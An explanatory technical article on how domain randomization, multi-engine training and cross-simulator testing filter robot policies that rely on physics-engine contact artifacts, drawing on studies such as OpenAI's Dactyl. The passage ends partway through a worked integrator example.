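# Domain randomization and cross-simulator testing as filters on simulator-exploiting robot behaviors

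## Simulated contact and the three filters

Domain randomization is a technique for training robot controllers in simulation. It randomly varies properties of the simulated world, such as masses, friction or delays, between trials so that the controller cannot rely on the details of one version. Robotics laboratories use it because simulators are imperfect, especially where bodies touch. A robot can learn a gait or a grasp that works only because the simulator computes contact wrongly, and the behavior then fails on the physical machine. Two other practices address the same problem: training one controller on several simulators, and running the finished controller in a simulator not used to train it. Most published experiments on these practices measure how well a controller performs after it moves to a new simulator or a real robot, not whether the practices remove behaviors that rely on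 simulator errors. Determining whether they do requires some knowledge of how simulators compute contact.

### Learning from a simulator

Roboticists call the learned controller a policy. It is a rule, usually a neural network, that turns the robot's observations into actions. In reinforcement learning the policy improves by trial and error. At each time step t the robot is in a state sₜ (its joint angles and speeds, the positions of nearby objects), the policy picks an action aₜ such as a set of motor torques, and the simulator computes the next state. A reward function, which an engineer has written beforehand, turns each step into a number: so many points for moving forward, a deduction for falling. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, define the quantity that training tries to raise as the expected return

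J(θ, ξ) = E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where θ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters, ξ for the simulator's parameters (masses, friction coefficients, time delays), r for the reward and γ for a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less.

Nothing in this formula refers to a real robot. The simulator supplies every next state, so gaining speed from a faulty contact earns the same reward as gaining it by pushing off well. Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Contact Models in Robotics* that a policy needs days or years of simulated experience, which means billions of calls to the simulator. Over that many trials, random variation in the policy's actions will trigger rare faults, and the update rule strengthens whatever came before a high reward. The word "exploit" therefore implies no intent. Muratore and colleagues recount that the roboticist Rodney Brooks warned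 in 1992 of controllers that overfit to effects found only in simulation.

### One step of a physics engine

A simulator's physics engine computes how simulated bodies move and collide. Common engines include MuJoCo, PhysX and Bullet. An engine advances time in steps, typically of a few milliseconds, and repeats the same sequence of calculations at each step.

Simulated contact begins with collision detection. The engine represents each body as convex pieces and computes a signed distance for each nearby pair, positive when there is a gap and negative when the pieces overlap. Real solid bodies hardly overlap, but simulated ones do constantly because the engine advances time in steps. For example, a foot 1 mm above the floor and falling at 1 m/s will be 1 mm below the floor after a 2 ms step.

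Next the engine needs a contact force for every pair that touches. Le Lidec and colleagues list three laws that the force should obey:

- The Signorini condition: a surface can push and never pull, and it stops pushing once the bodies separate. If λ is the pushing impulse and c the speed of separation, then λ ≥ 0, c ≥ 0 and λ·c = 0.
- Coulomb's law: friction cannot exceed the pushing force times a friction coefficient μ. The permitted forces form a cone.
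- The maximum dissipation principle: where a contact slides, friction takes the direction that removes the most energy, which is straight against the sliding.

The force at one contact changes the motion at all the others, so the engine has to solve for all the contact forces together. Combined, the three laws form a nonlinear complementarity problem, which is non-convex and can have infinitely many solutions. Engines rarely try to solve this problem exactly. They simplify the laws, stop the calculation early, or both. A common method, projected Gauss-Seidel, corrects the force at one contact at a time while holding the rest fixed, and repeats this for all the contacts until it reaches a tolerance or a fixed number of iterations. If the iterations run out first, the engine uses forces that do not quite satisfy even the simplified laws.

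Time integration comes last. The engine adds the effects of motors, gravity and contact to the old velocities, then moves each body by its new velocity times the length of the step. It deals with any remaining overlap at the next step.

### Soft and hard contacts

Engines differ most visibly in how fast they remove an overlap between bodies. MuJoCo treats contact as soft. *Rigid constraint model*, a documentation page for Genesis, a newer simulator that follows MuJoCo's convention, gives the target acceleration as −bφ̇ − kφ, where φ is the violation of the contact constraint, b acts like a damper and k acts like a spring. The overlap shrinks over roughly one time constant. MuJoCo's default is 0.02 s, according to *MuJoCo Integration*, a manual page for Newton, another simulator that can pass its contacts to MuJoCo. This equals ten steps of 2 ms. PhysX treats contact as a hard constraint and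 pushes overlapping bodies apart within the step, up to a maximum speed that the user can set.

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, measured the difference by placing a simulated can in a basket at 300 poses, with no robot present. PhysX, with a 4 ms step and the settings of a popular benchmark, removed the overlap in 2.6 ms. The can flew off in 91% of the poses, at a median speed of 8.77 m/s. MuJoCo, with its default settings, took 38.6 ms and threw the can in 5% of the poses. The settings mattered as much as the choice of simulator. MuJoCo threw the can in 42% of poses with a time constant of 8 ms, and PhysX threw it in none once Zhou and colleagues capped the separation speed at 0.1 m/s.

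That result also helps because papers disagree on whether PhysX contact is soft or hard, and a removal time in milliseconds is more useful than either label. *Dojo* (Howell, Le Cleac'h and colleagues, 2022) lists it as "soft", Zhou and colleagues call it hard, and Le Lidec and colleagues class PhysX's default solver among those that can handle hard contacts.

Hard and soft contact both produce contact artifacts, which are simulated contact responses that real bodies would not show and that come from the engine's approximations or errors. Hard contact can fling objects. Soft contact can let them sink into each other. When Howell and colleagues dropped a model of the humanoid robot Atlas in MuJoCo at a low simulation rate, its feet went centimeters into the floor. They also report that bodies creep slowly when they should be at rest and exert forces on each other without touching. Howell and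 colleagues were presenting a rival engine, but MuJoCo's developers acknowledge the relaxation behind these effects. The developers attribute many of their contact model's advantages to dropping the strict complementarity condition, the rule that a contact cannot push and separate at once.

### What each contact model gives up

Le Lidec and colleagues classified the contact models used in robotics by the physical laws they satisfy. They rewrote the solvers in one code base to compare the mathematics without differences in programming, so their results describe the models, not the commercial or open-source programs as shipped.

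| Contact model | Engines that use it | Law relaxed | Effect on a sliding cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear complementarity | Bullet, ODE, PhysX, DART | Coulomb's law (a pyramid stands in for the cone) and maximum dissipation | Friction leans toward the pyramid's corners and the cube drifts sideways |
| Cone complementarity | MuJoCo, Drake | Signorini condition | The cube rides above the surface, bounces and loses the wrong amount of energy |
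| RaiSim's model | RaiSim | Maximum dissipation | Friction no longer points straight against the motion, so the cube loses too little energy |
| Nonlinear complementarity | Dojo and some research solvers | None | The cube follows the analytical solution, provided the solver converges |

The size of such an artifact is predictable. In the cone model, a sliding body rides above the surface at a height equal to the time step times the friction coefficient μ times the sliding speed. With a 2 ms step, a μ of 0.5 and a speed of 1 m/s, the height is 1 mm. The gap shrinks with a shorter step and vanishes when sliding stops. MuJoCo also adds a small compliance to make the problem easier to solve and the answer unique. Le Lidec and colleagues judge that this compliance has no physical justification. When they applied compliance along the surface as well, dry friction disappeared and a standing robot's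 feet oscillated instead of staying still.

Errors of this size can matter to a whole robot, depending on the ground. Le Lidec and colleagues tested a four-legged robot, Solo-12, under a conventional controller that continually replans its motion. On flat ground with good grip (μ = 0.9), the choice of contact model hardly changed the robot's speed. On bumpy, slippery ground (μ = 0.3), its speed under the cone model and RaiSim's model differed significantly from its speed under the full contact laws. The relaxed laws introduce errors when contacts slide, so a policy that slides its feet has far more simulator error available to exploit than one that plants them. However, the controller in this experiment was not learned, and the result shows only how motion differs between models, so it gives no evidence about exploitation.

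### Engines compared with each other and with reality

In *Simulation Tools for Model-Based Robotics* (2015), Erez, Tassa and Todorov, who disclose that they developed MuJoCo, built the same scenes in five engines: Bullet, Havok, MuJoCo, ODE and PhysX. They tested each engine's self-consistency by computing a reference run with a time step of 1/64 ms, then lengthening the step and measuring how far the motion deviated from that reference. MuJoCo deviated least overall. PhysX and Havok deviated most, and both at that time left out Coriolis forces, which arise in rotating systems.

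Erez and colleagues' grasping test is the most relevant here. A simulated hand gripped a capsule with fixed finger settings while the arm swung about, and they looked for the longest time step at which the capsule stayed in the hand. It was 16 ms in MuJoCo, 2 ms in PhysX, 1/4 ms in ODE and 1/32 ms in Bullet. They tried steps a factor of two apart and had no working finger controller for Havok. The grasp held in all four engines when the step was short enough. In their view, an engine running at longer steps in effect simulates a different physics, in which the same grasp no longer holds.

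Self-consistency does not show that the fine-step motion is right. In *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021) compared three engines with 550 recorded tosses of a 10 cm acrylic cube onto a wooden table. For each engine, they searched for the friction, stiffness and damping that best reproduced the real trajectories. Even with the best settings, the simulated cube's position was off by an average of 13.5% of its width in Drake, 14.9% in Bullet and 25.1% in MuJoCo, and its orientation was off by 16.5 degrees in Drake and Bullet and 21.7 in MuJoCo. MuJoCo was the least accurate of the three, although it had been the most self-consistent engine in the 2015 comparison. Both findings can hold because an engine can solve a contact law very precisely even if the law does not match an acrylic cube. MuJoCo's softened law spread each impact over a longer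 time with lower peak forces.

A tilt test on the real cube and table gave a friction coefficient of 0.18, but the best fit was 0.10 in Drake, 0.22 in MuJoCo and 0.36 in Bullet. Acosta and colleagues suggest that each contact model may need its own value to make up for effects it leaves out. A simulator's friction coefficient is thus partly a correction factor for that simulator, and using the measured value in two engines does not give them the same friction.

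Acosta and colleagues also used recordings of 22 jumps by Cassie, a two-legged robot. They fed the recorded motor torques into Drake and MuJoCo and compared the simulated and real motion over 50 ms around each landing. They left out Bullet because it could not natively represent the inertia of the motors and gearboxes. Both engines reproduced the vertical motion of the pelvis well over a wide range of contact settings. Both did badly on landings where the back of the foot struck first, possibly because they model contact as points, which cannot resist twisting as a real sole can. Acosta and colleagues conclude that engines capture the bulk motion of an impact. That is encouraging for transfer, but a learned exploit would depend on details that are lost in an average over recorded motions, and nobody had optimized those tosses and jumps to find the engines' weak spots.

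Engines have changed since these comparisons. Bullet's joint-based representation of robots, which Erez and colleagues could not get to work reliably with contact, later became its default. Within about two years, Acosta and colleagues described Drake's contact as a nonlinear spring and damper, Howell and colleagues as mainly a linear complementarity problem, and Le Lidec and colleagues as a convex optimization. PhysX 5.4.0 changed a collision-detection threshold that had made version 5.3.1 report contacts between bodies that did not touch. MuJoCo now offers an optional integrator that keeps stiff elements stable. Kaup, Wolff and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Nine Physics Engines for Reinforcement Learning Research*, warn that many available comparisons are outdated and that engine developers often supply them. The rankings from 2015 and 2021 are therefore records of particular versions,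 though the relaxed contact laws have lasted longer.

### Artifact, mismatch and exploit

When a policy works in simulation but fails on the robot, people tend to say it "exploited the simulator". They use the phrase for three situations that need to be distinguished.

The physics engine produces contact artifacts whether or not a policy exploits them, and they may well hurt the policy's performance. Zhou and colleagues recorded cases in which a policy placed an object correctly in a container and PhysX then threw it out. On five container tasks, such ejections occurred in 40 of the 44 failures of LingBot-VA, a policy that predicts video along with its actions. They also occurred in 19 of its successes, in some of which the object may have fallen back into the container. An artifact in a successful episode therefore does not show that the policy relied on it.

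An ordinary mismatch is a difference between the simulated robot and the real one that doesn't involve a faulty contact response. The model's leg may be 200 g too light, or its motors may respond too quickly. Muratore and colleagues mention simulations that underestimate friction, which makes the motor commands too weak to get the real robot moving. Such mismatches can make a policy fail on the real robot even if the engine it was trained in solves every contact perfectly.

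A simulator exploit is a learned behavior whose success depends on an artifact. To test for one, researchers can measure the policy's success rate in the unmodified simulator, remove only the artifact, and measure again. If the rate falls by more than chance would explain, the policy depended on the artifact; if it holds steady or rises, it did not. This test doesn't require a physical robot, and failure on a physical robot can't replace it, because a mismatch produces the same failure.

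Zhou and colleagues built a tool that nearly does this. It replays a recorded episode bit for bit, then reruns it with one parameter changed. One type of rerun caps the speed at which PhysX separates the ejected object, from 0.1 s before the artifact to 0.2 s after it. With this cap, LingBot-VA's success rate across the five tasks rose from 83.1% to 87.3%, so the artifact hurt this policy on balance.

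A fall in success shows an exploit only to the extent that the change to the simulator was confined to the artifact, and the same experiments show why that is hard to achieve. A replay repeats the recorded actions, so the policy cannot respond to the corrected physics. Zhou and colleagues also ran new episodes in which the policy could respond and the cap stayed on throughout. On one task, placing an object in a basket, LingBot-VA's success then fell from 87.5% to 50%, and that of a second policy, HyVLA, from 95% to 45.5%. These drops do not by themselves show heavy dependence on an artifact, because neither rate moved in the replays with the brief cap, and a cap that is always on also alters ordinary contacts that the task may need. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their measurement assumes the cap changes nothing the task requires.

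Dependence also comes in degrees. A walking policy whose step timing is tuned to a floor that yields by a few millimeters may stumble a little more often on a rigid one. The drop in its success rate measures its dependence, even though its gait shows no obvious exploit.

### The three filters and their two errors

Dynamics randomization is domain randomization applied to physics. Training aims to maximize the average return over many simulators rather than the return in one: J(θ) = E[J(θ, ξ)], where the parameters ξ are drawn at random from a chosen distribution. Muratore and colleagues report that the usual practice is to draw them once per episode. Randomization filters behaviors through the reward, since a behavior that succeeds under one set of parameters and fails under the rest has a low average return. However, a behavior can fail under some draws and still have the highest average.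 The filter also depends on which parameters engineers vary, and Acosta and colleagues observe that engineers seldom randomize contact parameters other than friction.

A simulator ensemble randomizes over whole simulators or dynamics models, not just parameters. One policy trains on all of them, so it should be less likely to learn a behavior that earns reward in only one.

The cross-engine test, or sim-to-sim transfer, comes after training. An engineer runs the finished policy, unchanged, in a physics engine that was not used in training, and rejects the policy if it fails. Muratore and colleagues describe work from 2018 in which policies were transferred between the Vortex and Bullet engines in both directions, and the two engines behaved notably differently even for simple rigid bodies.

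Each filter can err in two ways. A false alarm is a policy that fails the filter even though it relied on no artifact. The grasping test of Erez and colleagues shows how easily this can happen. At a 2 ms step, the capsule stayed in place in MuJoCo and would have dropped out in ODE, but ODE also predicts a firm hold once the step is short enough. In a filter that acts during training, the equivalent error is abandoning a sound behavior because it scores badly under some of the draws. A survivor is a simulator exploit that passes the filter. For example, a gait that exploits forces at a distance while sliding in MuJoCo might pass a test in another engine with the same cone model, since that engine relaxes the same law.

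A filter's suppression share, the fraction of exploit-dependent policies it eliminates, measures how well it works against exploits. The total number of policies that fail is a poor guide to this share. Suppose 10 of 100 policies depend on exploits, and a cross-engine test rejects 8 of them along with 18 of the 90 sound policies. The suppression share is 80%, but fewer than a third of the 26 rejected policies depended on exploits. An experimenter who records the 26 failures but doesn't run the removal test cannot tell this filter from one that rejected 26 sound policies and no exploit-dependent ones.

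## The case that randomized dynamics remove exploits

The argument for dynamics randomization assumes that a simulator exploit needs particular conditions, such as a certain friction coefficient or an exact motor delay. If those conditions change every episode, training favors behavior that works by ordinary mechanics, even if nobody has identified the simulator flaw behind the exploit.

Suppose a sound gait earns 100 points under any draw of the parameters, while an exploit earns 150 under the settings that suit it and 20 under the rest, because the robot falls. In a single simulator with suitable settings, training favors the exploit. If randomization produces those settings in only a tenth of the episodes, the exploit averages 0.1 × 150 + 0.9 × 20 = 33 points, a third of what the sound gait earns. To average more than the sound gait, the exploit would have to work in more than about 62%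 of the episodes.

By the same calculation, an exploit that works under every draw keeps its 150 points. The argument for randomization therefore holds only for exploits that work in a much narrower range of settings than the engineers draw from.

### Jakobi's envelope of noise

Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, developed this idea long before robotics laboratories adopted deep reinforcement learning. In evolutionary robotics, a genetic algorithm evolves small neural networks that control robots. It tests each network in several simulated trials and keeps those with the highest average scores. These networks are policies in the sense used here, though a different algorithm produces them.

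Jakobi starts from the fact that no simulation can copy the whole world. A designer models only some of the interactions between the robot and its surroundings, such as how wheel speed responds to a motor signal. Jakobi calls these the base set. A running simulation also needs values for everything else, which the designer or the program sets arbitrarily. He calls these implementation aspects. A controller can come to depend on them even though they have no counterpart in reality. By this definition, a contact artifact is an implementation aspect.

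In Jakobi's account, a controller will transfer if it is "base set exclusive", meaning that it depends on nothing outside the base set, and "base set robust", meaning that it tolerates errors in the model of the base set. Random variation produces both properties. The designer varies every implementation aspect so much that a controller can work only by ignoring it, and varies the base set slightly, by roughly the amount the model is likely to be wrong.

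The simulation has to vary between trials, not just within them, because controllers can come to rely on noise that is present in every trial, as Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey found in *Noise and The Reality Gap*.

Jakobi's first test used a Khepera, a wheeled robot less than 6 cm across, in a T-shaped maze. A lamp shone from one side of the first corridor, and at the junction the robot had to turn toward that side. To save computing time, Jakobi left the junction out of the simulation. The simulated robot drove down one corridor, and the program then moved it to the middle of a second corridor, facing the wall. A real robot would have the mouth of the first corridor behind it at that point, but the simulated robot had a solid wall there. A controller could have used this false wall to steer and then gone wrong in the real maze. Jakobi therefore made the sensor readings from that stretch of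 wall unreliable by setting them to their maximum in some trials, to low values in others and to random values in others still. He also varied the corridor's width from 13 to 23 cm, the robot's starting angle, the length of the lit stretch and the response of the wheels and sensors.

Jakobi then put one evolved network on the real robot and ran 60 trials, 20 in each of three corridor widths. The robot turned in the correct direction every time. The narrowest corridor was 11 cm wide, outside the range he had used in the simulation.

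The second test used a robot that hung from a gantry and steered by camera. It had to approach a white triangle and avoid a white square under lamps that flashed at different frequencies. Jakobi's simulation included only a few facts about vision, mainly that a pixel aimed at a black wall reads between 0 and 13 and a pixel aimed at either shape reads 14 or 15. It randomized how it generated values within those limits. On the real gantry, the controller succeeded in 195 of 200 trials. Sussex researchers had earlier evolved controllers for the same task directly on the physical gantry. Those controllers were about 80% reliable under steady lighting and failed completely under the flashing lamps.

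This comparison supports Jakobi's view that variation matters more than realism. Reality has no modelling errors, yet the controllers evolved in it still depended on one kind of lighting. However, the two sets of controllers differed in network design as well as training. Jakobi first tried the older design in his randomized simulation, but replaced it after repeated runs failed to produce a reliable controller. He acknowledges the general risk that, with enough variation, reliable controllers may not evolve at all.

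Both tests measured whether a controller worked on a real robot. Jakobi ran no version of the maze with the false wall left constant, so his results do not show that any controller would have used it. Neither simulation computed the kind of contact forces that produce contact artifacts. Jakobi later used an eight-legged robot in *Running Across the Reality Gap*. He found no need to vary that simulation for the controllers to walk on the real robot, so the result does not support randomization.

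Jakobi attaches two conditions to his argument, and both are hard to meet for contact. The designer must first identify the implementation aspects to vary, which Jakobi calls the hardest part because many of them are subtle by-products of the modelling. The variation must also leave nothing common to all versions, since a controller could rely on whatever stays the same. In the cone contact model, for example, varying the friction coefficient changes the height of the gap under a sliding body but never removes it.

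### The simulation optimization bias

In *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019) formalize part of the argument by defining a measure of how far training on a limited number of simulators overstates a policy's performance.

Training aims to maximize the expected return J(θ, ξ), averaged over the whole distribution of simulators, but it can only use a finite number n of draws. It therefore maximizes the sample average:

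Ĵₙ(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ J(θ, ξᵢ), for i = 1 to n.

The simulation optimization bias is the expected difference between the best score on the sample and the best score on the whole distribution:

b = E[ max Ĵₙ(θ) ] − max E[ J(θ, ξ) ],

where both maxima run over all policies θ.

The bias is never negative. On any sample of simulators, the best-scoring policy scores at least as well as any fixed policy, and a fixed policy's score averaged over all possible samples equals its true value. The expected best score is therefore at least as high as the true value of the truly best policy. In practice it is usually higher, because the policy that scores best on a sample tends to be one that happens to suit those simulators.

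Suppose simulators come in two equally common types, A and B. One policy exploits a quirk of type A, scoring 10 there and 0 in type B, and another does the reverse, so each averages 5. A sound policy scores 8 in both types and therefore has the highest average.

- With one simulator, training always picks an exploit and reports a score of 10. The bias is 2.
- With two simulators, both are of the same type half the time, and an exploit wins with 10. Otherwise each exploit averages 5 and the sound policy wins with 8. The expected best score is 9 and the bias is 1.
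- With four simulators, an exploit wins only if all four are of the same type, which happens one time in eight. The bias is 0.25.

Muratore and colleagues prove that the bias cannot grow as the sample does. Take n + 1 simulators and leave out each one in turn, which gives n + 1 overlapping groups of n. A policy's average over all the simulators equals the average of its group averages. When training maximizes over the full set, one policy has to serve every group. If it could choose a different policy for each group, the total could only be higher or the same. Each group is itself a random sample of n simulators, so on average

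E[ max Ĵₙ₊₁(θ) ] ≤ E[ max Ĵₙ(θ) ].

The second term in the definition of the bias does not depend on n, so the bias falls or stays level as n grows. The inequality does not show how fast it falls. In a worked example, a catapult may be on Mars or Venus, and the policy has to keep the flight as low as possible. After 30 draws, the bias was still about 0.9 m of height.

Their training method, SPOTA, bases its stopping rule on this result. It trains a candidate policy on one sample of simulators and several reference policies on fresh samples. Then it measures how much each reference policy outperforms the candidate on the simulators used to train that reference policy. If an upper confidence bound on that gap is too large, SPOTA starts again with more simulators.

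Muratore and colleagues tested it on two physical devices: a plate that tilts to keep a ball at its center, and a cart that balances a pole. Policies trained with randomization transferred in most cases. Policies trained on one simulator, with the manufacturer's parameter values, solved both tasks in simulation but failed on the hardware in all but 2 trials with the plate and in every trial with the cart. These failures were probably not contact exploits, because both devices were simulated with equations of motion derived for each one, not with a general contact solver. Muratore and colleagues suggest a wrong value for viscous friction as one explanation for the failures on the plate. The gap between simulation and reality was larger on the cart for all the policies, which they attribute to effects missing from the model, such as wear on a plastic gear.

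The theorem measures bias relative to the distribution of simulators, not relative to reality, and this limit matters more here than the choice of devices. If every simulator in the distribution has the same artifact, exploiting it raises the best score on both the sample and the distribution, so the exploit does not show up in the bias. Muratore and colleagues assume that the real system lies within the distribution, but acknowledge that nobody can guarantee this. The mathematics therefore supports the claim that randomization removes exploits that fail in other simulators drawn from the distribution, but not exploits that work in all of them.

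### The Dactyl hand

The most detailed test on a physical hand came from OpenAI's Dactyl project. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) trained a policy for a five-fingered robot hand with 24 degrees of freedom. The hand has to turn a block lying on its palm to a target orientation, and it gets a new target each time it succeeds. A trial on the robot ends when the hand drops the block, spends 80 seconds on one target or completes 50 rotations.

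Andrychowicz and colleagues trained in MuJoCo with a time step of 8 ms, and the policy chose a new action every 80 ms. A step that long can produce contact artifacts. For instance, the cone model's gap under a sliding body would be four times as large as at 2 ms. They call their simulation a rough approximation. It applied torque directly to the joints, whereas tendons move the real hand's joints, and it treated all bodies as rigid, although real ones deform on contact.

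At the start of each episode, the simulator drew new values for seven kinds of physical quantity and held them fixed until the episode ended.

| Quantity | Random change |
|---|---|
| Object dimensions | × 0.95 to 1.05 |
| Masses of the object and the hand's links | × 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Surface friction | × 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Joint damping | × 0.3 to 3.0 |
| Strength of the motors' response | × 0.75 to 1.5 |
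| Joint limits | Gaussian offset, 0.15 rad |
| Gravity, in each direction | Gaussian offset, 0.4 m/s² |

The researchers also added effects that the MuJoCo model lacked:

- **Backlash.** Tendons have slack, so a real joint does not respond at once when a motor reverses. A simple model scaled down the policy's actions until the slack was used up. The amount of slack came from measurements and varied from episode to episode.
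- **Delays.** Each motor had a 50% chance of acting one step late, by about 80 ms, for a whole episode.
- **Random forces.** In each episode, the simulator drew a probability between 0.1% and 10%. At every step it then pushed the object in a random direction with that probability. The typical push in each direction equalled the object's mass times 1 m/s² and faded slowly.
- **Noise and lost tracking.** The simulator disturbed the policy's actions and sometimes froze the tracked position of a fingertip, as the real motion-capture system did.

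The simulator also lengthened the physics steps by random amounts that averaged between 0.1 and 0.8 ms, depending on the episode. This was the only one of these changes that altered the engine's numerical procedure rather than the model it was simulating. The steps grew by at most 10% on average, a small change compared with the factors of two in the grasping test of Erez and colleagues.

Andrychowicz and colleagues used measurement as well as randomization. They fitted 264 parameters to recorded movements of the real hand and centered many of the randomization ranges on the fitted values. They found it important for the centers to be physically reasonable.

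Training used about 100 years of simulated experience. Episodes lasted at most 400 simulated seconds, so training included at least seven million different draws. With a sample that large, the simulation optimization bias should be small. Any remaining dependence on the simulator would more likely involve features that all the draws shared.

#### Leaving out parts of the randomization

To find out which parts mattered, the researchers trained five policies, one with everything included and four with something left out. They ran each policy for ten trials on the real hand and interleaved the trials in case the robot's condition changed. The table gives the number of consecutive rotations.

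| Training environment | Median | Mean | Worst and best trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| All randomizations | 13 | 18.8 | 1 and 50 |
| No observation noise | 8.5 | 15.1 | 1 and 45 |
| No physics randomization | 2 | 3.5 | 1 and 7 |
| No added effects | 2 | 3.5 | 0 and 16 |
| No randomization | 0 | 1.1 | 0 and 6 |

The policy trained with all randomizations reached a median of 50 in simulation, the maximum possible, so a large gap remained even for the best of the five. Leaving out observation noise made little clear difference when motion-capture cameras tracked the block precisely. It mattered more when the system had to estimate the block's position from ordinary video, where the median fell from 11.5 to 3.5.

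Ten trials is a small sample, and results varied widely between trials. But six of the ten trials with full randomization beat the best trial without physics randomization, so luck in the trials is unlikely to explain the difference. Luck in training is harder to exclude because each row represents a single trained policy. Andrychowicz and colleagues report almost no instability in training, but they are referring to scores in simulation, and policies with equal scores there can behave differently on a robot.

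Without randomization, a policy learned to rotate the block in about 3 simulated years, or an hour and a half of real time. With full randomization, it took about 100 simulated years, or 50 hours, to reach the same performance. This is some evidence that randomization removes exploits, as its advocates claim. The quick solutions evidently depended on details of one simulator, and the policy had to learn others once those details changed.

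#### Mismatch or exploit

The quick solutions may have depended on contact artifacts, or they may have been tuned to motors without delay and joints without slack, which would be an ordinary mismatch between the simulator and the robot.

The ablation gives the second explanation some support. When the researchers left out only the added effects but still varied masses, friction and gravity, the median fell from 13 to 2. Two of the added effects, backlash and delay, are properties of the real hand that the basic simulation lacked. The random forces in the same group are closer to Jakobi's idea, since a grasp that depends on a delicate, unphysical balance should not survive repeated pushes. Andrychowicz and colleagues removed the whole group at once, so their results don't show how much each effect contributed.

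Andrychowicz and colleagues do not trace any grasp to a contact artifact, either in the paper or in its appendices. The failures they describe on the real hand have other causes or no established one. The hand most often dropped the object while tilting the wrist down. Sometimes it dropped the object soon after the start, perhaps because the policy had wrongly estimated some property of its surroundings, and sometimes an edge of the object caught in a screw hole that the simulation did not include. The policies did use many grasps that people use, such as the tripod and the tip pinch. This is mild evidence that they did not depend on unrealistic physics, but the researchers do not describe the grasps that a policy learned without randomization, so the two cannot be compared.

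To test whether randomization removed exploits, the researchers could have run all five policies in simulation at the 8 ms time step and again at a much shorter one, which shrinks the gap under sliding bodies. If the policy trained without randomization had lost far more of its success than the others, that would have suggested it relied on simulator artifacts. The published ablation shows that randomization improved transfer, but the claim that it did so by removing exploits is an inference.

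#### Memory and unfamiliar objects

The successful policy used an LSTM, a recurrent neural network with a memory that carries information from one step to the next. Andrychowicz and colleagues compared it with policies that responded only to the current observation. With full randomization, the policy with memory reached its median of 13 rotations on the real hand, and two versions without memory reached 3.5 and 3. The trials were run at different times, so this comparison is weaker than the ablation. In simulation without randomization, policies with and without memory learned equally fast and well, so memory helped only when the dynamics varied.

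The researchers' explanation is that a policy with memory can adapt to the current draw. They found that its internal state after five seconds usually revealed whether the block was larger or smaller than average. The calculation at the start of this section assumed one fixed behavior for all draws, but a policy that can tell the draws apart could in principle use an exploit only in the settings where it works.

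Other objects transferred less well. The researchers adapted the policy to an octagonal prism, keeping the randomizations they had designed for the block, and it achieved a median of 30 rotations in simulation but 5 on the robot. With a sphere, the hand managed no more than a few rotations in a row. Andrychowicz and colleagues offer two possible reasons, though they tested neither. They had not randomized any of MuJoCo's parameters for rolling, and rolling objects may be more sensitive to details missing from the model, such as the screw holes. The first explanation would mean that the policy had come to depend on a feature that never varied, as Jakobi's argument predicts.

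### Other robots and wider ranges

Dactyl built on earlier work with a simpler task. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017), Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained a robot arm to push a puck to a target, also using a policy with memory. Muratore and colleagues count this method among those that transferred from simulation to reality without any data from the real robot.

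Research on legged robots links randomization to overfitting more directly. In *Learning Memory-Based Control for Human-Scale Bipedal Locomotion* (2020), Siekmann and colleagues trained walking policies for the two-legged robot Cassie. In simulation, policies with memory did better than those without, but on the real robot they did better only if they had been trained with dynamics randomization. Siekmann and colleagues conclude that memory made it easier to overfit to the simulated physics and that randomization prevented this. A policy can overfit in this sense by relying on wrong masses and delays or on contact artifacts, and the result does not show which of these randomization removed.

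In all of these projects, engineers chose the ranges by hand. If the ranges are too narrow, fragile exploits still earn reward. If they are too wide at the start, the policy may learn nothing. OpenAI's next project with the same type of hand, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), introduced automatic domain randomization to deal with this. Training begins in a single simulator with no variation, and the variation grows as the policy improves. From time to time, the algorithm sets one parameter to the edge of its current range and measures how well the policy does. It widens the range at that edge if the policy does well enough and narrows it if the policy does badly.

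Widening the range strengthens the filter against exploits that need a narrow setting. Suppose an exploit works only when the friction multiplier is between 0.9 and 1.0. It works in one episode in six when the multiplier is drawn uniformly from 0.7 to 1.3, but in only one in fifteen when the range is 0.5 to 2.0. With the rewards from the earlier example, the exploit's average reward falls from about 42 points to about 29, compared with 100 for the sound gait.

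Nvidia's *DeXtreme* (Handa and colleagues, 2022) later applied a form of automatic domain randomization to a four-fingered hand trained to reorient a cube in Isaac Gym, a simulator that uses PhysX. Success in both MuJoCo and PhysX suggests that the benefit for transfer does not depend on one engine's contact model. In either engine, though, the algorithm widens only the ranges of parameters that engineers have listed. If they leave out rolling friction, as Dactyl's list did, its value stays the same however long the policy trains.

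## The case that several physics engines are needed

Automatic domain randomization can widen the range of any parameter an engineer lists, but some simulator errors do not belong to any parameter. Drawing new masses and friction coefficients for each episode does not change the engine's contact solver or its integrator, the routine that turns forces into motion. If an error in either one makes some movement earn reward, that movement earns reward in every episode. For example, randomizing mass or friction would not have corrected the collision threshold that caused the false contacts in PhysX 5.3.1.

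In *PolySim*, which describes a training system for humanoid robots, Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue that randomizing one simulator's parameters only explores a small region around that simulator's own dynamics. They propose training one policy in several engines at once. An exploit that depends on one engine's solver should then fail in episodes run in the other engines.

Some evidence suggests that physics engines differ in ways that parameter settings cannot remove. *Traversing the Reality Gap via Simulator Tuning* (2020) optimized the parameters of physics engines to match real-world data. This narrowed the gap between simulation and reality, but the best engine still seems to have depended on the task.

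### A foot that gains energy

A toy example shows how an integrator's error can persist through randomization. A foot with a mass m of 1 kg lands on a floor that acts as an undamped spring with a stiffness k of 10,000 N/m. The example ignores gravity during the contact. A real spring of this kind would return exactly the energy that the foot brought.

The integrator is explicit Euler, the simplest method available. It computes the new position x and the new velocity v from the old values of both, with a time step h of 1 ms:

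x′ = x + h·v

v′ = v − h·ω²·x, where ω² = k/m.

The energy of the foot and spring together is E = ½mv² + ½kx². If we put the new values into this formula, the mixed terms cancel and leave

E′ = (1 + ω²h²)·E.

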